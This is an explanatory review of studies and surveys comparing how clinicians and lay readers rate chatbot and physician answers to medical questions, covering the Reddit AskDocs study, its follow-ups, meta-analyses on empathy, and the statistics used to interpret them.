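# Lay trust in chatbot medical answers compared with physician answers

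## How the comparison studies work

Soon after ChatGPT was released in November 2022, researchers began asking people to rate chatbots' and doctors' answers to medical questions. In the best-known study, which Ayers and colleagues published in 2023, the raters were health professionals, and they mostly preferred the chatbot's answers. In a later experiment by Shekar and colleagues, the raters were lay readers (people without medical training). They trusted chatbot answers that doctors had marked as low in accuracy about as much as answers that doctors had written.

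Chatbots may now answer medical questions better than doctors, and the public may be unable to tell good advice from bad. Whether the ratings in the first and second results, respectively, support these conclusions depends on who wrote the answers, who rated them, and what information the raters had.

### How many people ask, and how far they trust the answers

About a third of American adults have asked a chatbot about health. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a figure of 34%, based on a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026. A quarter of adults said they use chatbots to work out what is causing their symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. KFF (2026), a US health-policy research organisation, found a similar share, 32%, in February and March when it asked about physical or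 mental health advice in the past year. In a May poll, KFF (2026) found that 29% use AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024.

Pew Research Center's *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?*, an October 2025 survey of 5,111 adults, found a lower share, with 22% getting health information from chatbots at least sometimes. The difference between that 22% and the 34% of the following June isn't reliable evidence of growth, because "at least sometimes" is a stricter test than "ever". KFF's two monthly figures are better evidence.

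King's College London's *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026) is based on a March 2026 survey of an online panel of 2,093 adults in Britain. A quarter had used a chatbot for health advice as well as contacting a GP or another NHS service, and 15% had used one instead. Respondents could choose both answers.

Stated trust varies far more than use does, and much of the variation seems to come from the wording of the questions. KFF found that 69% of people who had used AI for physical health advice trust it "a great deal" or "a fair amount" to provide reliable health information, compared with 18% of people who had not. Pew Research Center instead asked people who get health information from chatbots how accurate it is. Only 18% said extremely or very accurate, 23% said not too or not at all accurate, and most of the rest said "somewhat". Among people who get health information from health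 care providers, 65% chose the top two answers. Trusting a source "a fair amount" is a lower standard than calling it "very accurate". The choice of cutoff can also change the result greatly. In KFF's survey, 92% of users were at least somewhat satisfied with the quality of the answers about their physical health, but only 19% were very satisfied.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania found a similar split in an April 2025 survey. Among people who look up health information online, 63% called AI-generated health information reliable, including 55% who called it only "somewhat reliable". Much of the survey was about the AI summaries at the top of search results, so it is only indirect evidence about chatbots.

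The gap in trust between users and non-users is also hard to interpret. Using chatbots may lead people to trust them, or people who already trust them may be more likely to start using them. A survey taken at a single point in time cannot distinguish between these explanations. The same problem applies to Pew's finding that 45% of frequent users call the information highly accurate, compared with 13% of occasional users.

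People also differ in how well they think they can judge health information. In KFF's May poll, 56% of adults were at least somewhat confident that they could tell true health information from false when it came from AI, as were 69% of monthly users. The October 2025 Pew Research Center survey asked about health information from any source, and half of adults said it is at least somewhat difficult to judge whether it is accurate. Both surveys recorded people's opinions of their own judgement and did not test it.

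When surveys ask people to choose between doctors and AI in the abstract, far more choose doctors. In the King's College London survey, 78% of respondents said they would trust a doctor more for psychological therapy, and 5% said they would trust AI more. If an NHS-approved AI disagreed with a doctor's diagnosis, 7% said they would follow the AI. Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (2026) found that 3% of US adults were open to AI making a diagnosis on its own, 47% were open to it if a human does a final review, and 41% were not open to it at all.

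People who say in surveys that they trust doctors more than chatbots might still pick the chatbot's answer if shown two unsigned ones. Survey respondents are thinking of a doctor and a machine, while raters in comparison studies read two answers, often without knowing which came from the chatbot.

### The parts of a comparison study

Suppose a woman writes that one of her calves has been swollen and sore since a long flight, and asks whether she has pulled a muscle. A physician replies in two lines: this could be a blood clot, see someone today. A chatbot produces three hundred words, sympathetic and well ordered, which run through strains, cramps and clots, recommend resting the leg, and close with the advice to see a doctor if the swelling persists. (The example is invented. A good chatbot reply would lead with the clot.)

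Researchers can take patients' questions from a public forum, use messages that patients sent to a clinic, or write their own. Forum questions are real, but they come from people willing to ask strangers, and they often leave out things a doctor would want to know. In a consultation about a patient's calf, for example, the doctor would ask about medication and earlier clots before saying much. If the study allows only one question and one reply, neither the physician nor the chatbot can ask for these details, and the comparison omits a large part of what doctors do. Recruited participants reading about a stranger's leg also have nothing to lose by believing a wrong answer, unlike a patient reading about her own.

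Several well-known studies compare chatbot answers with short forum posts by volunteer doctors. Outscoring these quick, unpaid replies is a real result, but it provides little evidence of how a chatbot would compare with a doctor who is paid for the time and has the patient's record open. Researchers can commission physician replies instead, or match the lengths of the two answers, and either change could shrink or remove the gap.

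For the chatbot answers, researchers choose the model, its version, the instructions sent with the question, and whether to keep the first reply or pick among several. Even a short instruction such as "answer in under 100 words" changes what raters see. Several of the core studies used models from 2022 and 2023, whose error rates do not apply to 2026 models. The studies' findings about readers, such as how people react to a long and courteous answer, may be more likely to still hold, but this also needs to be checked.

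The meaning of a rating also depends on who gives it. A clinician (a doctor or other health professional) can notice that a chatbot's reply buries the one urgent possibility in the middle, while a lay reader may notice that the reply is kind, thorough and easy to follow. Both rate it from one to five, and they can give the same score even though they are drawing on different knowledge. Clinicians' ratings are therefore weak evidence about what the public trusts, and lay ratings are weak evidence about which answer is medically better.

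The results also depend on whether researchers ask raters to choose between the two replies or to score each one separately. Raters who must choose have to pick a winner even when they barely have a preference, so one source's replies could win every comparison by being only slightly better each time. Separate scores show the size of the gap, but they depend on how each rater uses the scale. Seeing both replies rather than only one also affects a rater's judgment, because a two-line reply looks much shorter beside a 300-word one than it does alone.

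The source label is what researchers tell raters about who wrote an answer. In a blind rating, they tell raters nothing, though raters can still guess, and a chatbot's tidy style may give it away. Other studies attach labels, sometimes deliberately false ones. Researchers may show the same text to one group as a doctor's work and to another as a chatbot's. If they assign the labels to raters at random, a difference between the groups comes from the label, since the words are the same. If every text carries its true label, nobody can tell how much of a difference in ratings comes from the writing and how much from the label.

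Only some studies have an accuracy key, a set of expert judgements that sorts the answers into accurate and inaccurate ones. The quality of a key depends on how good the experts were, how many there were, whether they knew who had written each answer, and how disagreements were handled. It also depends on the cut-off. If experts score answers for accuracy and the researchers split them into a higher and a lower group, a "low-accuracy" answer may be incomplete or slightly out of date without being plainly wrong. For example, every sentence in the chatbot's reply to the woman with the swollen calf might be true, but a doctor could still mark it down for failing to send her to be seen that day.

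### Quality, trust, willingness and accuracy

Perceived quality is how good a rater judges an answer to be. Trust is closer to a readiness to take the answer as true. Willingness to follow the advice goes further, but most studies only ask participants whether they would follow it, for example by seeing a doctor, and don't check whether they do. The same person can rate an answer differently on each measure. A reader may find an answer clear and considerate, only half believe it, and phone the doctor anyway.

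A Saudi survey of people with diabetes or high blood pressure shows the spread. In Alzghaibi (2026), in *Trust and verification in AI-enabled physician chatbots for chronic disease management*, 475 respondents gave their level of agreement with a series of statements about chatbots. About 45% agreed or strongly agreed that they trust the medical information a chatbot provides. Some 52% agreed that it is a reliable source of health information, and 67% that they feel comfortable relying on it for guidance alongside professional care. A researcher who had asked only one of these questions could have reported that a minority trust chatbots or that two-thirds rely on them comfortably. Pew's users also came out warmer on helpfulness than on accuracy: Kikuchi and colleagues found that 47% of chatbot health users call the information extremely or very helpful, well above the 18% who called it highly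 accurate in the earlier Pew survey. (The two surveys defined users differently, so the size of that gap should not be taken too seriously.)

Of those who had used AI for physical health advice, 58% told KFF that they later followed up with a doctor or other provider. In the King's College London survey, 21% of those who had used AI for health advice said they had at some point decided against seeking professional advice because of a chatbot's response. Some of them will have been right to do so, but the survey could not establish which ones.

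Verified accuracy is how correct an answer is according to a check made separately from the ratings under study. Lay ratings cannot establish it, however many there are. If a thousand readers find the calf reply trustworthy, that shows the reply is persuasive, but not whether they trust it too much. A study can test for overtrust, which means trust higher than an answer's accuracy warrants, only if it has an accuracy key or an equivalent check.

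### Reading the numbers

Most of the ratings come from five-point agreement scales, running from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 5 for "strongly agree". In Alzghaibi's survey, the statement "I trust the medical information provided by the AI physician chatbot" received 61 answers of 1, 58 of 2, 142 of 3, 103 of 4 and 107 of 5. The mean is 3.29. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the answers scatter around the mean, is 1.30, which is large for a five-point scale. Nearly a quarter of respondents chose the top answer and an eighth chose the bottom one, a spread that the mean alone doesn't show. Statements with similar means can also have different levels of agreement. Two others in the survey have means of 3.26 and 3.27, but 41% of respondents agreed with one and 46% with the other.

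A confidence interval shows how far a result might be off because the researchers surveyed only some people. For that trust item, the usual 95% interval runs from about 3.17 to 3.41. If one repeated the survey many times and computed the interval the same way each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true mean of the population sampled. KFF's margin of error applies the same idea to percentages, and its figure of 69% trust among users has a margin of plus or minus 6 points. Such intervals account only for chance in who was sampled. Alzghaibi recruited respondents through WhatsApp and Facebook support groups, and no interval corrects for missing the patients who don't join such groups.

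Comparison studies need extra care because their ratings are not independent. If 300 people rate answers to the same ten questions, the study has thousands of ratings but only ten questions, and a different ten might have produced the opposite result.

To compare gaps across studies with different scales, researchers often use a standardised difference. The commonest is Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation:

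d = (mean A − mean B) / standard deviation

With a standard deviation of 1.30, a gap of 0.26 points between average ratings gives a d of 0.2, and a gap of 0.65 points gives 0.5. By convention, 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. Even at a d of 0.5, the two sets of ratings overlap a great deal. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random rating from the better-liked set is higher than a random rating from the other set about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if the two sets did not differ.

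A difference is "statistically significant" if chance alone would rarely produce a gap at least that large, with the cutoff usually set at 5% of the time. A significant difference can still be small. With 5,000 people in each group, a gap of 0.06 points on the trust item would be significant, but nobody would notice it in practice.

The opposite error, treating a nonsignificant difference as evidence of equal trust, does more damage in this field. Suppose 50 people rate accurate answers, another 50 rate inaccurate ones, and the first group's mean trust is 0.2 points higher. With the same standard deviation, the 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly −0.3 to 0.7. The interval includes zero, so the researchers report no significant difference. But it also includes 0.7, which would be a d of more than 0.5. The study was too small to show whether readers trust the two sets equally.

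Showing that readers trust two sets of answers about equally requires a different test, called an equivalence test. Researchers decide beforehand what difference would be too small to matter, say 0.3 points, and then check whether the whole confidence interval for the difference falls between −0.3 and 0.3. They usually use a 90% interval, which is slightly narrower than a 95% interval. With 1,000 people in each group and an observed difference of 0.05, even the 95% interval would run from about −0.06 to 0.16, which would support the claim that readers trusted the two sets about equally.

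## Clinicians' blind ratings of chatbot and physician replies

The best-known comparison of chatbot and physician replies had no patients or other lay readers among its raters. Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, relied on five licensed health professionals, all of them co-authors of the paper. (Ruben and colleagues later repeated the comparison with lay readers.)

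### The Reddit study

The questions came from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum with about 474,000 members. Anyone can post a medical question there, and volunteers answer. Moderators check the credentials of volunteers who say they are health professionals. The researchers randomly selected 195 exchanges from October 2022, each with one member's question and a verified physician's first reply. On 22 and 23 December 2022, about three weeks after ChatGPT's release, they pasted the full text of each question into a new ChatGPT session, which ran on GPT-3.5, and saved the reply.

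Three of the five raters judged each exchange, for a total of 585 evaluations. They read the question and both replies, which appeared in random order as "response 1" and "response 2". The researchers had removed phrases that revealed the source, such as "I'm an artificial intelligence". Raters first chose the better response, then scored each one from 1 to 5 for the quality of its information and for its empathy or bedside manner.

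They preferred the chatbot's reply in 78.6% of evaluations, with a 95% interval from 75.0% to 81.8%. The scores for each reply, averaged over its three raters, also favoured the chatbot:

| | Chatbot | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Mean quality | 4.13 | 3.26 |
| Replies of good or very good quality | 78.5% | 22.1% |
| Replies below acceptable quality | 2.6% | 27.2% |
| Mean empathy | 3.65 | 2.15 |
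| Empathetic or very empathetic replies | 45.1% | 4.6% |
| Mean length in words | 211 | 52 |

Ayers and colleagues reported that 45.1% of the chatbot's replies were rated empathetic, meaning they averaged 4 or more on a five-point scale, compared with 4.6% of physicians' replies. The ratio, 9.8, is so high because very few physician replies reached that threshold. The chatbot's mean rating was 1.5 points higher, which is still a very large difference, but more than half of its replies also averaged below 4.

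The raters did not score accuracy separately or check specifically for made-up information. The researchers counted accuracy as part of the quality score, so raters could mark a reply down for an error they noticed, but nobody knows how often they did or how heavily they weighed it. The researchers averaged the three scores, arguing that quality and empathy, like figure skating, are matters of judgement with no correct answer to check against. That seems right for bedside manner, but it fits less well when the question is whether a person with a head injury needs to go to hospital.

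The blinding is also open to doubt. When the study came out in April 2023, James Davenport, a professor of information technology at the University of Bath, argued in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study comparing physician and AI chatbot responses* that length and style must have made the source obvious in practice. The paper reports no test of whether raters could guess the source. Weak blinding matters more than usual here because the raters were co-authors, which Ayers and colleagues listed as a possible source of bias. The raters had a stake in the study and could probably tell the sources apart, so they were not ideal judges, though none of this shows that they favoured the chatbot on purpose.

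### How much of the preference comes from length

The chatbot's replies were on average four times as long as the physicians'. A quarter of the physician replies had 17 words or fewer, and few raters would probably prefer a reply that short to two hundred words of organised advice.

Ayers and colleagues tested this by repeating the comparison with only the longer physician replies. The chatbot was preferred in 78.6% of evaluations overall, 71.4% when the physician's reply was longer than the median, and 62.0% when it was among the longest quarter. Assuming the halves and quarters are of equal size, the chatbot must have won about 86% of evaluations against the shorter half of physician replies and about 81% against the next quarter, so the sharpest drop came with the longest replies.

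Even the longest quarter of physician replies, which starts at about 62 words, was not very long. Given an overall mean of 52 words and a lower quartile of 17, the replies in that quarter cannot have averaged more than about 173 words, and probably averaged far fewer. The study therefore contains no comparison at equal length.

The analysis makes it unlikely that the chatbot won only because so many physicians wrote just a line or two, since it also led physicians who wrote a full paragraph. That lead is less certain than it looks, though. The published interval for the 62.0% figure runs from 54.0% to 69.3%, about as wide as it would be if all of the roughly 147 ratings in that quarter were independent. But three raters judged each exchange. If they had always agreed, the interval would run from about 48% to 76%, which includes an even split. The right interval is somewhere between the two.

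The analysis can't show what would happen at equal length. The trend might continue until the preference disappears, or it might level off. The analysis also doesn't show that length itself caused the drop. Physicians who write more may also think harder about the question or pick questions they know more about. Davenport concluded that an equal-length comparison might not favour ChatGPT, a possibility the data neither confirm nor rule out.

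Length perhaps should not be removed from the comparison altogether, either. A longer reply can explain which symptoms would change the advice, which a patient may need to know, and raters who reward it for that are rewarding content. But Mirella Lapata, a professor of natural language processing at the University of Edinburgh, told the Science Media Centre that without control over length, nobody can tell whether raters judged content or merely style.

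### What "better" meant to the raters

Ayers and colleagues published summaries of six of the exchanges, with their scores. In one, a person had hit their head on a metal bar while running, had a lump, a headache and a sore neck, and asked whether to see a doctor. The physician listed eight warning signs, including vomiting, confusion, a worsening headache and a stiff neck, and told the person to rush to the emergency room if any developed in the next 24 hours.

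The chatbot gave a similar list but added advice. It recommended rest and a medical evaluation to rule out serious injury, and gave neck pain as a reason to see a doctor. It also explained that a concussion can occur without loss of consciousness and that symptoms may take hours or days to appear.

All three raters preferred the chatbot's reply, although the physician's reply had the higher mean quality score (4.67 against 4.33, a difference of one point in total across the three raters). At least one rater must therefore have scored the physician's reply higher on quality and still preferred the chatbot's. The mean empathy score was 4.67 for the chatbot and 2.33 for the physician.

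The headline figure of 78.6% comes from asking raters which response was better, not which had better information. Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing at Queen Mary University of London, told the Science Media Centre that "which response is better" was a rather vague question. Empathy is the obvious explanation for the raters' choice in this exchange, but a clinician might also prefer the chatbot's reply simply because it told the person to get checked, while the physician left them to work out whether a sore neck counted as a stiff one. The scores can't separate these explanations, and a one-point difference on one exchange is weak evidence for either.

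In another printed exchange, a person asked whether a cough that had lasted three to four weeks could damage their lungs. The physician suggested a decongestant and raised the possibility of mild asthma, which an inhaler might help. The chatbot's longer reply recommended fluids, a humidifier and a visit to a health care provider if the cough did not improve. The chatbot scored slightly higher on both quality (4.00 against 3.67) and empathy (3.00 against 2.67), but this time two of the three raters preferred the physician.

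The exchange about a swallowed toothpick is more worrying. The physician wrote that it had probably reached the intestines. The chatbot wrote that if the person had no symptoms, it was safe to assume the toothpick had already passed through the digestive system. Davenport thought the physician's reply was more accurate, but all three raters, who were health professionals, preferred the chatbot's. They gave it a near-perfect 4.67 for quality, against 3.33 for the physician's. Davenport is not a clinician, and the physician's reply was not very cautious either, since it said that many people swallow razor blades without issue. Still, the absence of pain does not establish where a toothpick is, and the study had no accuracy key that could settle whether the chatbot's reply deserved its score.

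Across the 195 exchanges, replies rated higher for quality also tended to be rated higher for empathy. The correlation was 0.59 for physician replies and 0.32 for chatbot replies, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Raters may have scored the information in kind replies more generously, or physicians who took the trouble to be kind may also have been more thorough.

### Cancer questions, with a word limit

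Chen, Parsa and colleagues (2024), in *Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Cancer Questions From Social Media*, addressed two of these problems more directly. They took 200 cancer questions from r/AskDocs, with verified physicians' replies, and told three chatbots to keep to 125 words, the average length of the physicians' replies. They also asked raters to score medical accuracy separately. The six raters were specialists in radiation oncology, medical oncology and palliative care, and three of them scored each reply without knowing its source. As in the earlier study, all the raters were co-authors.

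| | Physicians | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length in words | 125 | 136 | 140 | 198 |
| Medical accuracy | 3.16 | 3.31 | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Overall quality | 3.00 | 3.25 | 3.52 | 3.56 |
| Overall empathy | 2.43 | 3.17 | 3.28 | 3.62 |

Anthropic's chatbot Claude scored highest for quality and empathy, but it routinely exceeded the word limit by 60 to 70 words, so the results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are more useful. GPT-3.5 led the physicians by 0.25 points on quality and 0.74 on empathy, compared with 0.87 and 1.50 in the study by Ayers and colleagues. The smaller leads are consistent with length having helped GPT-3.5 in the earlier study, but the questions, physicians and raters also differed, so length may not be the only reason. GPT-3.5's lead of 0.15 points on accuracy was not statistically significant.

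GPT-4's 140-word replies outscored physicians' replies by 0.52 points on quality, 0.85 on empathy and 0.41 on accuracy, all statistically significant differences. Among the results from Reddit questions, this is the best evidence that clinicians preferred chatbot replies for reasons other than length.

However, the word limit matched the lengths of physician and chatbot replies only on average. The confidence interval that Chen and colleagues reported for the physicians' mean length implies a standard deviation of at least 80 words, compared with at most about 22 for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Some physicians must have written long replies and many must have written short ones, while replies from those two chatbots stayed near 140 words. A rater would often still have seen a short physician reply next to a much longer chatbot reply.

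The same specialists rated accuracy, quality and empathy at the same time, so a well-written reply could have raised all three scores. They also rated replies outside their own subspecialties. Their accuracy scores are more informative than a lay reader's impression, but they are not a verified measure of accuracy.

Clinicians rated the chatbots' replies as easier to read than the physicians' (3.42 to 3.79, compared with 3.07), but a standard formula based on word and sentence length put the physicians' replies at about a tenth-grade reading level and GPT-3.5's at about twelfth grade. A frightened patient might notice that difference, though an oncologist probably won't.

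### Questions about autism, from a paid service

Clinicians did not always prefer the chatbot. In *Physician Versus Large Language Model Chatbot Responses to Web-Based Questions*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 239 questions in Chinese from 100 autism consultations on DXY, a large Chinese medical platform. Three chief physicians blindly rated the original physicians' replies and replies from GPT-4 and ERNIE Bot, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, and picked one favourite out of three. These raters specialised in child psychiatry and pediatric health care and were again co-authors.

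In 717 evaluations, the raters chose the physician's reply 46.9% of the time, GPT-4's 34.9% and ERNIE Bot's 18.3%. The two chatbots together received a small majority, and they may have split the votes of raters who like chatbot replies. But the physicians would probably still have beaten GPT-4 in a two-way choice, because GPT-4 would have needed at least 109 of ERNIE Bot's 131 votes to win.

GPT-4 scored clearly higher than the physicians on empathy (3.64 against 3.13). The two were about level on correctness (3.73 against 3.66), a difference well within chance. The physicians scored higher on relevance (3.75 against 3.69) and usefulness (3.54 against 3.40). The raters preferred the physicians' replies even though these were less empathetic and no more correct, apparently because they gave people more of what they had asked for. He and colleagues noted that many of the askers wanted something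 local and specific, such as the name of a specialist or a Chinese book about autism. The physicians also responded better when a patient had described the condition wrongly, whereas the chatbots gave inaccurate information.

### The pooled results on empathy

*AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 studies, one from 2023 and 14 from 2024. In 13 of them, at least one chatbot scored significantly higher for empathy than the health professionals. The review looked only at empathy, so its results are not evidence that chatbot replies were more accurate or that raters thought they were.

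The pooled analysis covers the 13 studies whose results could be combined, all of which used versions of ChatGPT. It leaves out the study by Chen and colleagues to avoid counting its physicians twice. The pooled standardised difference in empathy scores was 0.87 in ChatGPT's favour, with a 95% interval from 0.54 to 1.20. This is a large difference. If scores follow a bell curve, a random ChatGPT reply would score higher on empathy than a random human one about 73% of the time.

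Results from individual studies ranged from −0.99 to 2.08, and an estimated 97% of the variation between studies reflects real differences rather than chance (I² = 97%). The average of 0.87 therefore combines very different situations and poorly predicts the result for any particular clinic or patient. Splitting the studies by model did not explain the variation. The nine GPT-4 studies averaged 1.03 and the four GPT-3.5 studies averaged 0.51, but the difference was not statistically significant.

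The raters also varied. Health professionals were the only raters in five of the 15 studies, including those by Ayers et al., Chen et al. and He et al. Six more combined professionals with lay readers or with patients standing in for the person who had asked the question. The others used patients alone, medical students, psychology trainees, or researchers who coded transcripts. No study had the people who asked the questions rate the answers they received. The pooled finding that chatbots were rated more empathetic therefore can't be attributed to patients or clinicians alone.

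Both of the studies that favoured humans involved skin conditions. In one, dermatologists' replies beat GPT-3.5's by a wide margin, −0.99 on the standardised scale. Physician and non-physician raters both preferred the dermatologists' replies, but only the physicians' preference was statistically significant. In the other, researchers counted empathetic phrases in conversations and found more in the dermatologists' messages than in those from Med-PaLM 2, a Google model built for medical questions. The lack of any instruction to sound empathetic doesn't explain Med-PaLM 2's result very well, because the chatbots in the other studies weren't given one either. Two studies are too few to say whether dermatology differs from other specialties.

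Howcroft and colleagues judged the risk of bias serious in six of the studies and moderate in the other nine. Fourteen used unvalidated measures of empathy, often a single question with a five-point scale. In the other study, patients with multiple sclerosis rated the replies on an established ten-item questionnaire, and the difference was only 0.15. That might be because a few sympathetic phrases raise the score less on a fuller questionnaire, but one study can't show this.

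In a study of breast reconstruction questions, medical students rated full and brief ChatGPT replies. ChatGPT scored significantly higher on empathy than the surgeons and other clinicians when both kinds of reply were combined, but not when the brief replies were considered alone. This fits the idea that length makes a reply seem kinder, though the study was so small that a real advantage for the brief replies could easily have gone undetected.

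A newer meta-analysis, *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, 2026), included ten studies and pooled four of them, finding a standardised difference in empathy of 1.02 (95% interval 0.44 to 1.60). It adds little new evidence because three of those four studies were already in the pool of Howcroft and colleagues. The study by Ayers and colleagues was not among the four. The review had no registered protocol and used no formal tool to assess bias.

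The figure of 1.02 is also hard to reproduce. For the three shared studies, Howcroft and colleagues calculated differences of 1.44, 0.80 and 0.15. The fourth study, on inflammatory bowel disease, found essentially no difference. The four values average about 0.6, so Richter must have calculated at least some of them differently, and reports having to fill in some of the estimates of spread. The review also gives the 9.8 from the Reddit study as an odds ratio, but it is a ratio of percentages (the odds ratio would be about 17). The direction of the result is probably right, but I² was again high, at 73%, and the exact size is unreliable.

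Neither meta-analysis covers the chatbots of 2026. Howcroft and colleagues wrote that the literature did not yet include evaluations of GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, both released in 2025. Richter's search ended in March 2025, and the studies it found mostly used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It is reasonable to expect newer models to make fewer mistakes, but harder to guess whether clinicians would prefer their replies by a wider margin. Nello Cristianini, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Bath, told the Science Media Centre in 2023 that developers could use ratings like these to train their models. Such training could raise a model's ratings faster than it improves the medical quality of its replies.

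### Are forum posts a fair comparison?

Critics of the Reddit study objected that volunteers' forum posts are a weak standard. Mhairi Aitken, an ethics researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, told the Science Media Centre that a comparison with physicians' replies in actual care would probably turn out differently. In *Machine-Made Empathy?*, a letter to the journal, Vannacci, Bonaiuti and Ravaldi (2023) objected that the tones differed, because the physicians wrote as people do on social media while the chatbot wrote in its standard chat style. They suggested that the replies might have been more comparable if the researchers had told the chatbot to answer like a Reddit user.

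In their paper, Ayers and colleagues named the use of forum exchanges as the study's main limitation. They used these exchanges partly because ChatGPT did not then comply with HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of medical records, so they could not give it messages from a health system. They said that removing the identifying details could have changed the questions and the chatbot's replies. They also noted that public data allow other researchers to check and repeat the work. UC San Diego's announcement, *Study finds ChatGPT outperforms physicians in providing high-quality, empathetic advice*, adds that the team wanted a large and diverse sample.

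These reasons explain the choice of Reddit but don't answer the objection. The researchers' better defence is the length analysis, in which the chatbot was still rated higher than the physicians who had written most. They also proposed only that chatbots could draft replies for clinicians to edit, and a draft can be useful even if a doctor with time and the patient's record would have written something better. Cristianini thought the comparison was fair on its own terms, since both sides saw only the question, but added that answering from text alone comes naturally to a chatbot and not to a doctor.

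If forum posts are a weak standard, the chatbot's lead should shrink against physicians who have more reason to try. The empathy results partly fit this prediction. The three Reddit studies pooled by Howcroft and colleagues found standardised differences of 1.91 (Ayers and colleagues), 1.44 and 0.97, all above the average of 0.87. The difference in the autism study was 0.80, and He and colleagues suggested that physicians may take more care in paid consultations, though they also pointed to the language and the kind of questions. Health professionals answered their own patients, with access to the patients' records, in only two of the 15 studies. One, on messages to an internal medicine service, found a difference of 0.48 in favour of GPT-4. The other, the dermatology study, found a difference of −0.99.

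Some studies that didn't use Reddit also found large differences, including 1.42 for questions about thyroid conditions and 2.08 for replies to patients' complaints, where the human writers were patient relations officers. The studies differ in so many ways that nobody can confidently attribute the smaller gaps to better comparators. A direct test would put the same questions to forum volunteers and to paid physicians with access to the patients' records, then have the same raters compare both sets of answers with the same chatbot replies.

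How much the objection matters also depends on who is asking. Someone choosing between a chatbot and a post on r/AskDocs faces almost exactly the comparison that Ayers and colleagues made, except that the post may never get an answer. For someone who can message their own doctor, the two studies with access to records are closer to the real choice, but their results conflict.

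## Patients' and lay readers' ratings of chatbot and physician replies

Later writers often misreport the Reddit result. Two reviews, *Large Language Models and Empathy* and *The hope and the hype of artificial intelligence for syncope management*, state that patients preferred the chatbot's replies, but the raters were health professionals. Lay readers later rated some of the same exchanges and also scored the chatbot higher. But when patients compared the chatbot's replies with answers from an edited book or messages from working oncologists, the chatbot at best matched them, and it did far worse on treatment decisions.

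### Lay readers and the Reddit exchanges

Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, randomly selected 65 of the 195 exchanges that Ayers and colleagues had used, leaving out replies that asked the patient for more information. They recruited people in the United States through Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk, two websites that pay people for small tasks, and analysed the ratings of 1,454 of them. Each participant read one question and one reply, imagined being the patient, and rated the reply from 1 to 5 on quality, empathy, trust, how good it was, and how much they would like a doctor to respond that way.

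The researchers randomly assigned each participant to see either the chatbot's reply or the physician's. They separately decided whether to label that reply as written by a chatbot or by a physician. Every reply had a label, so the ratings were not blind.

| Actual writer | Stated writer | Trust | Quality | Empathy | Participants analysed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Physician | 3.94 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 475 |
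| Chatbot | Chatbot | 3.58 | 3.94 | 3.30 | 246 |
| Physician | Physician | 3.12 | 3.22 | 2.58 | 503 |
| Physician | Chatbot | 2.76 | 3.10 | 2.33 | 230 |

Participants trusted the chatbot's replies 0.82 points more than the physicians', whichever label the replies carried. They also trusted both kinds of reply 0.36 points more when they thought a physician had written them. The two effects add together, so participants had the most trust in chatbot replies that the researchers had labelled as a physician's. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* summarises nine experiments on emotional support in which the label also mattered.

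The two groups given true labels are closest to ordinary life. Participants who knew they were reading a chatbot's replies rated them 3.58 for trust, while those who knew they were reading a physician's replies rated them 3.12. Any dislike of chatbots was too weak to cancel the advantage of the chatbot's text.

The label changed trust about twice as much as it changed perceived quality, which differed by only 0.19 points on average. Perhaps participants judged quality mostly from the text and took a physician's name as another reason to believe it.

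Lay readers rated the chatbot's replies higher in quality than the physicians' by 0.84 points when replies were labeled as a chatbot's and by 0.97 when they were labeled as a physician's. Clinicians had rated the chatbot's replies 0.87 points higher on the full set of exchanges. The match is partly luck, because each lay reader saw only one reply while the clinicians saw two side by side, but it suggests that the original preference was not unique to the five clinicians, who were also co-authors.

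The size of the chatbot's lead in empathy is less certain. Ruben and colleagues reported overall averages, ignoring the labels, of 3.25 for the chatbot and 2.60 for the physicians. An overall average should normally lie between the averages for the two labels, but 3.25 is below both chatbot figures in the table and 2.60 is above both physician figures. The chatbot leads by 0.65 points in the overall averages and by about a full point in the table.

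The researchers also reported very large standardised effects. Their test statistics imply that they averaged the scores for each question and compared about 60 questions, instead of treating 1,454 people as independent. This is a sensible precaution, but averaging removes much of the variation between individuals, so the effects look larger than they would for single readers. Under the chatbot label, each reply's average comes from only about four people.

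### Who dropped out of the analysis

Ruben and colleagues recruited 2,484 people and excluded 1,030 of them (41%). Participants had to pass an attention check, summarise the patient's question accurately, and correctly report who had supposedly written the reply. Of those who remained, 978 had seen the physician label and 476 had seen the chatbot label.

If the researchers split the recruits evenly between the labels, they kept about 79% of the people who were shown the physician label and 38% of those who were shown the chatbot label. The check on the stated author is the most likely cause of this difference. The instructions told everyone that the question came from AskDocs, where people expect doctors to answer, so participants who skimmed past the label would probably have guessed "physician". That guess led to removal only for people who had been shown the chatbot label.

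Some participants may also have read the chatbot label and not believed it, particularly if the reply seemed warm. Excluding them would remove people who thought well of the reply, which would lower the average rating under the chatbot label and exaggerate the label's effect. Exclusions could also have the opposite effect if people who are enthusiastic about AI are more likely to remember that a chatbot wrote the reply, because the remaining participants would then have rated it unusually highly.

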